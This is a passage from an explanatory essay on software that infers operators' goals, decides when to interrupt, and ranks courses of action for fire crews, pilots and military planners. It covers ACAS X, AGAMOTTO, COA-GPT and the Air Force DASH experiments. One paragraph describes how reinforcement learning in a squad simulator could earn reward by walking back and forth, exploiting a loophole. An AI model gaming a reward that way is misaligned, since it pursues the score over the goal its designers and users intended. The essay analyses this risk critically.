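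An organisation can work out beforehand what the operator will want. Military orders already include the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end for people who cannot ask for new orders. Smack Technologies, a Californian start-up, says it will put such statements into a wrist-worn device called Alpha. Its chief executive, Andy Markoff, a former Marine Raider, told Military Times that "we're essentially encoding commander's intent". By this he means the goal, what makes sense for the wider theatre of operations, and how troops at the front should pursue it, including constraints and agreements with adjacent units. The device would show options on a flexible forearm screen, and the soldier would still decide.

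These are a developer's claims about an unfinished product. Alpha had been in development for about four months when Markoff described it, and he expected a working prototype within a year. Stone, reporting for Reuters in August 2026, described a $61 million funding round and talks with the Marine Corps and the Navy, which are evidence of interest in the company but not of performance. Alpha is supposed to draw on Omega, Smack's planning software. Military Times' *Defense startup's AI aims to make every munition count* (2026) describes a 14-minute company video of Omega, which Markoff says covers everything from long-range planning to what to do right now. A promotional video can't establish how often the software misreads an order.

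Misreading is a real risk because a statement of intent is deliberately short. Suppose the order is to hold a bridge so that a relief convoy can cross by dawn. A lieutenant who finds the bridge destroyed will look for another crossing, because the purpose is to get the convoy across. Software that stored only "hold the bridge" can't make that change. It needs the purpose, the limits (no artillery near the village, perhaps) and a way to decide between them when they conflict. A commander rarely says in two sentences how much delay is acceptable to avoid endangering the village. Someone on the staff or at the software company, or a language model, has to make that judgement, and the soldier reading the screen may never learn what it was.

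### Inferring a goal from actions

Software that infers goals starts with a list of possible goals and checks which would explain the operator's actions. This method, called Bayesian plan recognition, applies Bayes' rule to goals as fusion applies it to events. It needs a starting (prior) probability for each goal and the probability that a person with that goal would act as the operator did.

The second probability can come from a model of planning. The software works out the best way to reach each goal, then treats an action as less likely the worse it is than the best one. A common form makes the probability proportional to e^(−βd), where d is how much worse the action is and β is how closely people keep to the best plan. If an action wastes 20 seconds and β is 0.1 per second, the action is about 0.14 (e^(−2)) times as likely as the best one. A long detour away from the bedroom is therefore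 good evidence that the leader isn't heading there, while a two-second detour is very weak evidence.

Sometimes two goals predict the same actions. Suppose the leader turns the crew round and walks towards the stairs. The leader may be withdrawing everybody, with a prior probability of 0.6. Or the leader may be taking the firefighter who is low on air to the stairs before going back to search the bedroom, with a probability of 0.4. Either goal would produce these first moves with a probability of 0.9, so the probability of a full withdrawal is:

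0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.6

The answer is the same as the prior. Better sensors would not help, because the leader has not yet done anything that distinguishes the goals. At the top of the stairs the leader sends one firefighter down and asks for a replacement. If that request has a probability of 0.1 from a leader who is withdrawing and 0.7 from one who plans to return, the probability of a return becomes:

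0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.82

Until then, the system can still give advice that serves both goals, such as a warning that smoke is filling the stairwell. Horvitz recommended this kind of restraint in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), where he advised doing less but doing it correctly. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. When LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar to the most likely week.

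Actions also depend on what people believe. A leader who walks towards a blocked staircase may not know it is blocked. Software that assumes the leader can see everything on its map will attribute the walk to some other goal, when the useful response is to mention the blockage. *Satori*, an assistant for augmented-reality headsets, which overlay text and images on the wearer's view, therefore models the wearer's beliefs as well as desires and intentions. *Satori* (2024) describes a trial in which 16 people did four household tasks, including making coffee and connecting a games console. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) notes that this kind of guidance can go wrong when the wearer does something outside the camera's view, and that asking for frequent confirmation interrupts the task.

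### When to speak

A correct inference does not mean that the system should speak. Horvitz treated this as a choice under uncertainty, with a value for each of four outcomes: the program acts or does nothing, and the user either wants the service or doesn't. The four values reduce to two costs. C1 is the cost of an unwanted interruption, and C2 is the cost of silence when help is wanted. If p is the probability that help is wanted, speaking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1 and silence has an expected cost of p × C2. Speaking is better when:

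p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

With C1 at 0.3 and C2 at 0.6, the threshold is 0.33. If a heavy workload raises C1 to 0.8, the threshold rises to 0.57. A system that estimates the probability at 0.45 should therefore speak in the first case but not in the second. Estimating the workload, perhaps from sensors on the body, is a separate problem.

Horvitz noted that the threshold for speaking rises when the operator is absorbed in another task and falls when the operator is rushed, because silence then does more harm. A leader in a burning corridor is both absorbed and rushed. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the harm of interrupting (C1) to the harm of staying silent, so if the emergency doubles both, the threshold stays at 0.33. A designer who silences the system whenever the operator is busy ignores the harm of staying silent.

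For safety advice, p in this rule should be the probability that the information would help the operator, whether or not the operator would have asked for it. LookOut estimated whether a user wanted to schedule something, which the user generally knew. Klein's lieutenant, however, badly needed information about a basement even though he did not want it. If the advice may be wrong, speaking is worth less, so the threshold should rise.

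Horvitz added a third choice, which is to ask. Suppose the costs are as follows:

| | Help is wanted | Help is not wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Give the advice | 0 | 0.3 |
| Ask first | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Stay silent | 0.6 | 0 |

Silence is then best when the probability that help is wanted is below 0.2, asking is best between 0.2 and 0.5, and giving the advice is best above 0.5. This works well for email, but in the corridor a question may interrupt almost as much as the advice would. If asking carried a penalty of 0.3 when help is wanted and 0.25 when it is not, it would never be the best choice.

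The system can also wait before speaking. Horvitz found that people wanted time to read a message before accepting help with it, and wanted more time for longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut delayed its offers to match. A warning about the stairs could wait until a radio call ends if the stairs will stay passable that long.

### Assistants that offer help unasked

Recent experiments with assistants of this kind mostly use smart glasses and everyday activities. To test their system, ProAgent, Yang and colleagues recruited 20 students and postdoctoral researchers, who recorded 92 hours of their lives in five cities with wearable cameras and a phone. The volunteers then marked when they would have accepted help, such as being told bus times as they approached a stop. ProAgent's timing was up to 27.7 per cent more accurate than that of the methods they compared it with, with up to 20.5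 per cent fewer false detections. The other methods tended to speak as soon as they detected a menu or a product, even if the wearer was not interested in it.

In one test of ProAgent, Yang and colleagues removed the filter that holds back messages when the wearer seems to be attending to something else or the message repeats an earlier one. The number of reminders nearly doubled, but the system's F1 score, which combines the share of needs it caught with the share of its offers that were right, hardly changed. A standard accuracy score can therefore fail to show a large increase in interruptions. ProAgent also took 4.5 seconds on average to reach a decision, which is slow for someone fighting a fire, though acceptable for someone checking bus times.

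*Pro²Assist* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks with a fixed order of steps. Twenty people wearing augmented-reality glasses made tea, a quesadilla, a hot dog or one of two kinds of sandwich, in sessions that averaged about five and a half minutes. Ninety per cent of them found the assistant useful. On a separate set of 1,089 samples taken from existing videos, the system was right 86.9 per cent of the time about whether to offer help, with missed and false detections both below 8 per cent. It identified the current step 93.6 per cent of the time, but the person's progress within that step only 77.2 per cent of the time. Because these figures come from prepared samples, they don't give the rate of false interruptions in the live trial.

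Advice needs the right content as well as the right timing. One rival model in the live trial was right about whether to speak 68.4 per cent of the time but identified the step only 32.6 per cent of the time, so it would often have spoken at a suitable moment about the wrong thing. *MemoProAgent* (2026) reports a similar pattern for reminders that rely on a person's past. A language model succeeded 96 per cent of the time with the right memory at the right time, but only 38 per cent without the timing and 15 per cent without the memory.

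Asking the model for a probability instead of a message can improve decisions about when to speak. In a 2026 competition for wearable assistants, systems had to choose after every eight seconds of video whether to interrupt. Umapathi (2026), in *Ambient @ EgoProactive 2026*, describes an entry that came first among large models. Its model answers only yes or no, and the software decides using the probabilities of those two answers. This raised the average F1 score across the two choices by 0.249 compared with letting the model write freely. The method also produces a probability, which Horvitz's threshold requires, but it is useful for that purpose only if it matches how often help is wanted.

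When a system checks frequently, even a small error rate per check can produce frequent false alarms. Chen (2026), in *Speak When You See It*, tested models on videos of people following recipes. Every five seconds, each model had to judge whether the current step was complete and whether the cook had made a mistake. A single false alarm meant the model failed the whole step, and two models without special training failed more than half of the mistake-free steps for this reason. Chen's training method reduced the share of checks that raised a false alarm from 18 to 7 per cent. But at twelve checks a minute, a 7 per cent rate would still produce at least one false alarm in 58 per cent of minutes if the errors were independent (1 − 0.93¹² = 0.58). *From Seeing to Acting* (2026) argues for measuring missed, premature, late and unnecessary interventions separately. The paper is right, because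 each has a different remedy, and an operator who gets a false alarm every other minute will probably switch the system off.

### DARPA's task guidance programme

The nearest military counterpart is DARPA's Perceptually-enabled Task Guidance (PTG) programme. According to DARPA's *PTG* page, the programme is needed because mechanics have to repair more types of equipment and medics have to perform more procedures over longer periods. DARPA (2021) asked for assistants that could decide how much to tell a user and when, by combining models of the user's knowledge, actions, attention and emotions. The assistants also had to respond to unexpected events that might change the user's goals.

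MIT Lincoln Laboratory independently evaluated the teams' prototypes over four weeks. Its staff deliberately did the wrong task, or made small mistakes in the right one, to test whether each system would detect the error. They also tested the systems in difficult lighting. The prototypes had mixed results in recognising errors, and none was clearly the best.

*Design and Implementation of the Transparent, Interpretable, and Multimodal (TIM) AR Personal Assistant* (McGowan, Rulff and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that grew out of the programme. TIM runs on a Microsoft HoloLens 2 headset, and its developers began with simple recipes because these have distinct physical steps. One of its two reasoning methods stores a task as a graph. Each step leads to the next only when an object has reached the required state, so "spread nut butter" is complete when there is nut butter on the tortilla.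 This lets the software detect a step that is missing or done out of order. With this method, the goal is already encoded, so the software only has to infer how far along the person is.

McGowan and colleagues tried parts of TIM on battlefield medicine and on helicopter copilots. In a training video, the software correctly detected each step of applying a seal to a chest wound. The copilot example follows one participant through three attempts at the same flight. Errors in one procedure fell from over 70 per cent to zero between the first and second attempts, while errors appeared in another procedure around the change from preflight checks to flight. The participant had flown the same task before, which alone could explain the improvement. McGowan and colleagues call their findings qualitative, and the findings are better evidence that such a system can track a trained procedure than that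 it improves anyone's performance.

### Goals that change, conflict or become a number

An emergency crew's goal, unlike a recipe's, can change partway through, for example if a firefighter collapses during a search. After observing the crew search for ten minutes, a system might assign a probability of 0.98 to searching as the goal and 0.02 to withdrawing. Suppose the leader then does something that is five times as likely if the goal is to withdraw. If the system assumes that goals never change, the probability of withdrawal rises to only 0.09. If it allows a 10 per cent chance that the goal has just switched, the probability rises to 0.40. Allowing for switches makes the system respond much faster, but it will also misread more pauses and detours as changes of goal. A stated or encoded goal changes only when somebody enters a new one, and in an emergency nobody may have time to do so.

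People tell one another about new goals, and the system may not hear them. They also reject advice for temporary reasons. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* warns against treating every dismissal as a permanent preference. A leader who dismisses three air warnings because the crew is already leaving will still want air warnings on the next job.

When a system supports a team, it may have to choose whose goal to follow. A firefighter who is low on air may want to leave while the leader wants to search. If each carries a device that serves its own wearer, the devices will give contradictory advice to two people who need to stay together. Averaging their wishes is no better, because it could favour waiting in the corridor, which uses air and finds nobody. Fire services settle such conflicts through rank and through limits that apply to everyone, such as a minimum air reserve, and software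 could encode the same rules. Markoff's reference to constraints and agreements with adjacent units suggests a similar approach. But McGowan and colleagues say that supporting several people on one task needs further work. In their trials, Yang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues judged the assistance by each wearer's own needs.

The hardest failure to notice occurs when designers replace the goal with something easier to measure. A fire service that judged its system by rooms searched per minute would get advice to keep searching. The share of suggestions that people accept is also an unreliable measure, because people can accept useless or harmful suggestions.

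Chen tested a simple rule on benchmarks for these assistants. The rule never looks at the video. It reports a mistake 25 seconds into every step and declares the step complete at 30 seconds. On one benchmark, it reached an F1 score of 0.373 for detecting mistakes, while the best published system had 0.27. The benchmark accepts an alarm within 15 seconds of the marked mistake, and the marks cluster at the ends of steps, so an alarm after a well-chosen delay is often close enough. The score was meant to measure whether a system could see mistakes, but it mostly depended on whether the system spoke at a typical time.

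Chen then trained a model on pairs of moments from the same recording, each equally long after its step began. The step was finished in only one of the two, so elapsed time could not be used to distinguish them. The model ranked the finished step higher in 90 to 92 per cent of test pairs, compared with 65 per cent for a rule based on how long each instruction usually takes. On the benchmark that the timer had beaten, the model confirmed 59 per cent of mistake-free steps in time, while the timer confirmed none. The model's F1 score for mistakes was still only about 0.25, so a comparison on that score alone would favour the timer.

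## Generating and ranking courses of action

Once the software has an estimate of the situation and a goal, it can list the crew's options and rank them. The standard way to rank them is by expected loss. For each option, the software multiplies how bad each outcome would be by how probable it is, then adds up the results. The option with the smallest total ranks first.

### Ranking by expected loss

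Suppose the fire service has set the loss at 100 if the old man dies and 300 if the crew dies, which is 100 for each of its three members. Flashover, when nearly everything in a hot room ignites at once, has a probability of 0.13 during a search and would kill the crew and anyone in the bedroom. Without flashover, the crew would save an occupant 60 per cent of the time. If the crew withdraws, an occupant will die. Fusion has put the probability that the man is in the bedroom at 0.875, so the expected losses are:

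- Search: 0.13 × (300 + 87.5) + 0.87 × 0.4 × 87.5 = 80.8
- Withdraw: 0.875 × 100 = 87.5

The software recommends a search. But if the dispatcher's log entry only repeated the leader's radio message, the probability is still 0.67 (two-thirds, before rounding). The crew should then leave the corridor, because withdrawing has an expected loss of 66.7 and searching has one of 70.9. The software would be recommending the search only because it counted one report twice.

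The choice depends just as much on the other numbers. Even with a 0.875 probability that the man is in the bedroom, withdrawing becomes the better choice once the probability of flashover passes 0.149. Probably no one could estimate the risk in a real corridor to within two percentage points. A recommendation to search, given alone, doesn't show how close the options are. It would be more useful to tell the leader that searching is better only if the probability that the man is in the bedroom is above about 0.75. The leader would then know which fact matters, and could ask the dispatcher who saw the movement at the window.

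The losses of 100 and 300 are value judgements. If the service set the loss of the crew at 360, the software would recommend withdrawing in both cases, and at 250 it would recommend searching in both. No experiment can show which number is right, because the question is how much danger to firefighters is justified by a chance of saving a stranger. Someone in the fire service with the authority to answer that question has to choose the weights and defend them afterwards, or the software will use a programmer's defaults.

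Ranking also can't make up for a missing option. Suppose a crew outside could put a ladder to the bedroom window, with a 30 per cent chance of saving the man and no serious risk to itself. The expected loss would be 61.3 at an occupancy of 0.875, well below that of searching or withdrawing. Software that left out the ladder would rank the other two options correctly and still give poor advice, so the quality of the advice depends heavily on where the options come from.

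### Fixed rules

In the simplest systems, people write rules in advance that connect conditions to actions, and the software checks a few measurements against them. For example, if the walk back to the stairs uses 40 bar of air and the service requires a reserve of 50, the software recommends that a firefighter leave when the gauge reaches 90. TCAS, the collision warning system that airliners have carried since the 1990s, works largely this way. It projects both aircraft's flight paths forward and recommends a climb or descent if the time to closest approach falls below a threshold.

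Anyone can check such a rule by hand, and operators can learn it in training. Park, Shim and Kim (2026) reviewed rule-based military planners and planners that learn from data in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*. They credit the rule-based planners with the interpretability that armed forces need to justify a decision. They also note that military secrecy makes public evaluations of complete planning systems scarce.

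Rules usually fail in situations that their designers did not foresee. Leaving at 90 bar is wrong if the stairs are on fire and there is a balcony two metres away. The designers can add an exception for that, but after a few dozen exceptions it becomes hard to tell how changing one will affect the rest.

### Solving the problem in advance

An encounter between two aircraft is simple enough that a computer can work out the best advice for nearly every case beforehand. This is the idea behind ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored as a successor to TCAS. Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed the method. They described an encounter by a state, s, made up of a few numbers: the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time until the two are closest horizontally, and the advice the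 pilot has already received.

The method is dynamic programming, which rests on an equation that the mathematician Richard Bellman published in the 1950s:

V(s) = min over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

V(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s onwards. C(s, a) is the immediate cost of giving advice a, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′. The sum runs over all possible next states. The computer starts at the moment of closest approach, where the cost is known, and works backwards one second at a time. The largest cost by far is for a near mid-air collision, which means passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Alerts also have a small cost, because needless ones disrupt flights and lead pilots to ignore alerts.

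In a much simplified example with invented penalties, a near-collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an alert carries a penalty of 10. If the system alerts now, the probability of a near-collision is 0.001, so the expected penalty is 10 + 10 = 20. If it waits, there is a 0.7 probability that the other aircraft will turn away by itself, which carries no penalty. Otherwise the system has to alert late, when the probability of a near-collision is 0.004 and the expected penalty is 10 + 40 = 50. The expected penalty for waiting is therefore 0.3 × 50 = 15, which is lower than 20, so the system should stay silent for now.

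The probabilities have to account for the pilot's response, because advice has no effect until the pilot acts on it. Early versions of the model assumed that every pilot responded after the same delay. In 2011 James Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer published a version with random responses, which allows for slow pilots. If a pilot has a one-in-six chance of starting the manoeuvre in each second, the average delay is five seconds, but 16 per cent of pilots will still not have started after ten. Suppose slow responses raise the probability of a near-collision to 0.002 after an early alert and 0.01 after a late one. The expected penalty is then 30 for alerting now and 0.3 × 110 = 33 for waiting, so the system should alert the pilot at once. Some pilots ignore the advice or do the opposite, and a model can allow for this too if its designers know how often it happens.

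All of this calculation happens before the flight. The aircraft's computer stores the resulting table of costs and consults it about once a second. Because the aircraft's sensors are imprecise, the computer looks up several possible states, weights their costs by each state's probability, and chooses the advice with the lowest total. The pilot hears a short instruction, such as to climb or level off.

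The main limit of such a table is its size. A coarse grid with 40 altitude differences, 25 vertical speeds for each aircraft, 40 times and 10 kinds of current advice has 10 million entries. Adding a second nearby aircraft would multiply that by 40,000. A burning building, with its doors, rooms, people and air supplies, has far too many possible states for any such table. The table also depends on the model used to compute it, and advice that is optimal under a slightly wrong model can be unsafe. When Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues analysed a development version of ACAS X mathematically in 2015, they found encounters in which its advice conflicted with what their proof showed to be safe. Designers can at least search a finished table for such cases before anyone flies with it.

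### Simulating many alternatives

If there are too many situations to solve in advance, the software can work on only the current one. Starting from that situation, it simulates each candidate plan many times with different random events, scores the outcomes and ranks the plans by their average score. Johan Schubert and colleagues at the Swedish Defence Research Agency applied this approach to many alternative plans for a mechanised battalion, a unit of several hundred soldiers in armoured vehicles.

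The flashover probability of 0.13 could come from such a simulator. If 130 of 1,000 simulated fires flash over, the typical sampling error is about 0.011, so the true rate in the simulator is probably between 0.11 and 0.15. That range just includes 0.149, the value at which the advice reverses. More runs would narrow the range, but they would not correct the error if the simulator treated an open window as closed.

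*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a US Army prototype that would give a squad or platoon leader a simulator of this kind. The prototype takes positions and routes from the Tactical Assault Kit map software and recreates the scene in a simulator with realistic terrain. In one mode, the leader watches a simulated squad carry out the leader's own plan. In the other, the software looks for a plan by reinforcement learning, trying actions repeatedly to learn which ones lead to the highest total reward. Like Bellman's problem, this one has states, actions and probabilities of moving between states, with a reward in place of a cost, but the software learns from simulated runs instead of calculating an answer for every state.

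In the test scenario, a squad of about ten soldiers attacks an enemy squad of similar size in a mock village at an army training centre in California. Corbett allows six hours for a result, since small units usually have only hours to plan, and uses a desktop computer costing $4,000 to $5,000. In early trials, a simulated squad could follow a route that a leader had drawn. The simulator leaves out many things a real squad would do, such as sending two soldiers ahead to scout, flying a drone, calling for artillery or having one group cover another as it moves. The software cannot test plans that depend on any of these, so it cannot rank them first.

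The rewards also have a large effect. The software gains 5 points for destroying the enemy squad and 0.45 for each enemy killed. It loses 0.5 for each of its own soldiers killed and another 5 if the whole squad dies. A plan that kills all ten enemies and loses nine of its own ten soldiers therefore scores 5 + 4.5 − 4.5 = 5, before some small adjustments, while a plan that avoids the fight scores about zero. Few squad leaders would rank the first plan higher. The rewards do not account for civilians.

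One of the small adjustments could also reward the software for walking back and forth. The software gains 0.002 for each decision that brings it closer to the enemy and loses only 0.0008 for each one that takes it further away. If it makes a decision at every step, walking back and forth could earn up to 3 points over a full run of 5,000 steps. Reinforcement learning is good at finding such loopholes. Corbett presents the rewards as a first attempt, and part of the project's purpose is to measure how changing them alters what the software learns.

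### Drafting plans with language models

A language model can draft a plan directly from an order, a map and some pages of doctrine, with no table or list of permitted actions. Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich of the US Army Research Laboratory built an early example, COA-GPT, in 2024. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) describes its steps. The commander and staff supply the mission as text and images, the model proposes courses of action within seconds, and the staff comment on them until the commander approves one. The system then simulates the plan in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II and reports a score and the casualties on each side. Language models have improved a great deal since, so COA-GPT's results don't show what current models can do. Later systems still divide the work between a model that proposes plans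 and something else that checks them.

A language model is useful here because it can propose actions that nobody listed in advance, such as using a fire engine's ladder to reach a window. But it might equally suggest the ladder when the window faces a courtyard that no fire engine can enter. The typical failure is a fluent, otherwise sensible plan that breaks one constraint, and the good writing makes the fault harder to see.

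One partial remedy is to make the model work from approved documents and cite them. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built such an assistant for the Brazilian Air Force. It runs on a laptop with no internet connection and finds passages in manuals to help analysts identify radars and other equipment in photographs, but it doesn't generate courses of action. The researchers gave the assistant and four image analysts the same ten multiple-choice questions on one manual. Three analysts answered all ten correctly and the fourth got eight, and they took 26.5 minutes on average. The assistant got eight in 7.1 minutes. This equals the lowest analyst's score, although Dantas and colleagues say that the assistant matched the human score.

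The assistant took 7.1 minutes when it gave only the letter of each answer. When it had to add a few lines of justification, which the researchers consider essential for checking its work, it took 20.3 minutes, longer than the fastest analyst. A smaller model got seven answers right without justifications and five with them, but the researchers also changed a setting that controls randomness, so the justifications may not fully explain the drop. No test has yet had the analysts use the assistant in their own work, and nobody knows whether it would improve or worsen their performance.

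*Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026) reports a related test in which three Brazilian fighter pilots rated three language models' answers to tactical questions. All three models gave weak answers to some of the same questions, which suggests that the search had supplied the wrong passages, a problem that a better language model would not fix.

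### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has run the largest public comparison of planning software with people, in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Companies and an Air Force software team spend about two weeks building tools in Las Vegas. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control centre, then try the tools in a simulated war. Each of the 2025 events covered one step in the Air Force's map of 52 decisions. DASH-1, in April 2025, covered deciding what could be done with an object on the map, such as attacking or resupplying it. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the Air Force claimed that the tools made this seven times as fast without adding mistakes.

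The next two events produced the figures that people usually quote:

| | DASH-2 (July 2025) | DASH-3 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose the best available weapon for a target | Build a whole course of action, with supporting forces, routes and timing |
| Software's speed | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Options in under a minute |
| People's speed | 3 options in about 16 minutes | Options in about 19 minutes |
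| Software's valid options | Errors about as common as people's; one tool at about 70% | 97% for the best tool |
| People's valid options | No figure given | 48% |

The DASH-2 times come from Major General Robert Claude, who spoke to reporters that September. Breaking Defense calculated from them that the software produced options 400 times as fast. But Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that recommendations came 16 times as fast and that there were 30 times as many of them. The two officers may have been measuring different things, such as the software alone and a crew using it.

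The software also suggested options that operators might have overlooked. One battle manager told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft, though a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger.

Some of the DASH-2 options would not have worked, however. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of software that chose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud, which can blind its sensor. This error is harder to catch than an absurd plan, because the operator has to know the weapon and check the forecast. Producing more options does not help much, because the errors are not independent. If the software ignores cloud, every infrared option it offers on an overcast day has the same fault. Two companies' tools each produced more than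 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. Nobody has time to read that many, so in practice the ranking largely determines which option the operator chooses.

A fixed rule that rejects infrared weapons when there is cloud would have caught the error. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in such checks. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, partly supports this explanation. It projected that a single change to one company's algorithm would have raised that company's share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent, but it describes no run with the change made.

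Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that in DASH-3, 97 per cent of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the people's. The simulation did not fully include weather, and organisers introduced airfield closures and delays by hand, so the result does not show that the software had learned to allow for cloud. DASH-3 was also a different task with different problems, so the change from 70 to 97 per cent does not show improvement.

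The 97 per cent score is for the best tool, while the 48 per cent score is for the people overall. Choosing the best tool after seeing the scores tends to overstate its accuracy. If seven tools each had a true accuracy of 90 per cent and produced 30 options, the best score would average about 97 per cent through luck. The Air Force did not publish the other tools' scores or the number of options, so readers cannot correct for this. But luck of that size could not explain the whole gap between 97 and 48 per cent.

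The test conditions explain more of the result. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Ohlund said the organisers had deliberately given operators problems outside their normal training and an hour to solve them under constant pressure. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of instructions and weapons data, which many of the people forgot or misremembered. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund said. The company with the winning tool had also reworked every spreadsheet and rewritten the text so that its software could use them, and the time of under a minute presumably excludes that work. The comparison is fair evidence that well-prepared software can beat stressed people at an unfamiliar task involving many facts, but much weaker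 evidence about how it would compare with experienced crews doing their usual job.

Henley also does not say who decided which options were viable, or by what criteria. In an earlier experiment, members of Ohlund's own team assessed the tools for speed, correctness, completeness and ease of use, according to an account on DVIDS, the US military's media service. If they also judged DASH-3, they were judging their own programme's work, perhaps knowing which plans came from software. Officers from outside the programme could have judged unlabelled plans instead. A viable plan is only one that could be carried out. The published figures do not show whether the software's plans were good, or whether crews who used the tools made better final choices than crews who did not. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating options is one of 13 steps in producing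 a plan.

Later rounds have been more complex but have produced few figures. In May 2026 the Air Force linked three steps, with one company's tool passing its output to another's. Henley reports in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* that the airmen and Space Force members who used the tools also served as "expert evaluators". One captain said his team could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that a single task had taken a week earlier, though the team had also had a week's practice. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that the data were still being analysed. Validity matters more when tools are linked, because if each of three steps is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only 73 per cent of the time.

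Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, from September 2026, is the newest release. It describes scenarios in which the rules for using force change partway through, and it compares crews' runs with and without the companies' tools. That is the right comparison, but the release gives no times or validity figures for either set of runs.

### What the scores leave out

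Gallitelli, an Italian army major, objects that planning of this kind favours whatever can be counted. COA-GPT's score adds 10 points for destroying an enemy unit or taking key ground and subtracts 10 for losing a friendly unit or having it retreat. A plan that kills the most enemies can therefore outrank one that surrounds them and avoids most of the fighting. The score leaves out the enemy's will to fight, how civilians will react and what happens a month later. Gallitelli compares it with the body count, the tally of enemy dead the Pentagon used to measure progress in Vietnam. Units inflated the tally to please their superiors. He cites a later historical study in which only 2 per cent of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure.

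Gallitelli's first criticism is that COA-GPT assumes every unit's exact position is known. That is never true in war, but designers can vary the enemy's position between simulator runs to see which plans still work when their estimate is wrong. His second criticism, about enemy morale, is harder to address because morale has no agreed scale. A designer can enter a number for it, but the plans will then be ranked as if that guess were a measurement. Gallitelli considers numbers indispensable for judging whether a force is large enough for its task, but he objects to treating them as predictions.

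Leaving the final choice to a person is the usual answer to such problems, and it is sound when a commander has hours to decide and a staff who can ask what the score omitted. COA-GPT leaves the decision to the commander, and Gallitelli accepts that this arrangement has real advantages, since the software can offer dozens of plans while a staff typically has time to compare two or three. The safeguard is weaker for a leader in the corridor who sees "search 80.8, withdraw 87.5" and cannot tell from those numbers whether the software left out the option of using a ladder or counted a radio message twice.

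Planners with more time can have the software rank the options under several sets of weights and look for an option that does well under all of them. If the outside crew has a 30 per cent chance of saving the man, the ladder ranks first whether the fire service gives the crew a weight of 250, 300 or 360, and under both estimates of how likely he is to be in the bedroom.

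## Showing a recommendation to a busy person

Ranking the ladder first is useful only if the leader knows about it. The leader is crawling through smoke, listening to the radio and watching two firefighters, and may have two or three seconds for a message. The software could give a fact (a crew outside can reach the bedroom window) or an instruction (withdraw). It could present one option or three, with or without a probability, by sight, sound or touch.

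### Situation or instruction

A status display shows the operator the current situation, while a command display shows what to do. Airliner cockpits have both. The artificial horizon shows whether the nose is up or down, and the flight director's bars show which way to steer.

A command display saves the operator from working out an action from the facts, but it removes a chance to notice that the facts are wrong. Crocoll and Coury tested this trade-off in *Status or Recommendation* (1990), using a simulated air-defence task in which people identified aircraft and decided whether to fire. One group saw the aid's identification of each aircraft as friendly, hostile or unknown, a second saw only its recommendation to fire or hold fire, and a third saw both. The aids generally helped. When they were wrong, performance fell least in the group that saw only the identification, so showing the identification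 alongside the recommendation did not fully protect the third group.

The best-known comparison with professional pilots is Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder's *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (2001). It compared a status display, which showed where ice had formed on the aircraft, with a command display, which recommended settings for pitch, power and flaps. Sarter and Schroeder chose icing because a wrong diagnosis can be worse than none. Ice on the wing can cause a stall that the pilot corrects by lowering the nose and adding power, but ice on the tailplane can cause one that requires nearly the opposite, pulling back and retracting the flaps.

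Twenty-seven pilots took part, nine with each display and nine with neither. Each flew 20 simulated approaches, and the aid was wrong on some of them. Both displays led to better handling than no display when their information was accurate, and to worse handling when it was inaccurate. The harm was greatest with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. With only nine pilots in each group, the size of the difference between the displays is uncertain, but its direction matches the earlier result.

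Later studies mostly support this. In 2007 Ericka Rovira and colleagues had 18 people match friendly units to enemy targets with aids that were right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent, wrong advice reduced accuracy more when the aid recommended a choice than when it only organised the information. At 60 per cent, wrong output of both kinds reduced accuracy. A status display can therefore also cause errors, since an operator can reason correctly from a false fact. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments and found that as more of a task was automated, people performed better while the automation worked and worse when it failed. The losses were most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action.

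Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable unless the aid is perfectly reliable. That is probably too strict. Suppose, as an invented example, that operators choose the right action 70 per cent of the time without an aid. With a status display, they choose it 85 per cent of the time when the display is right and 60 per cent when it is wrong. With a command display, the figures are 95 and 30 per cent.

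| How often the aid is right | No aid | Status display | Command display |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 75% | 69% |
| 75% | 70% | 79% | 79% |
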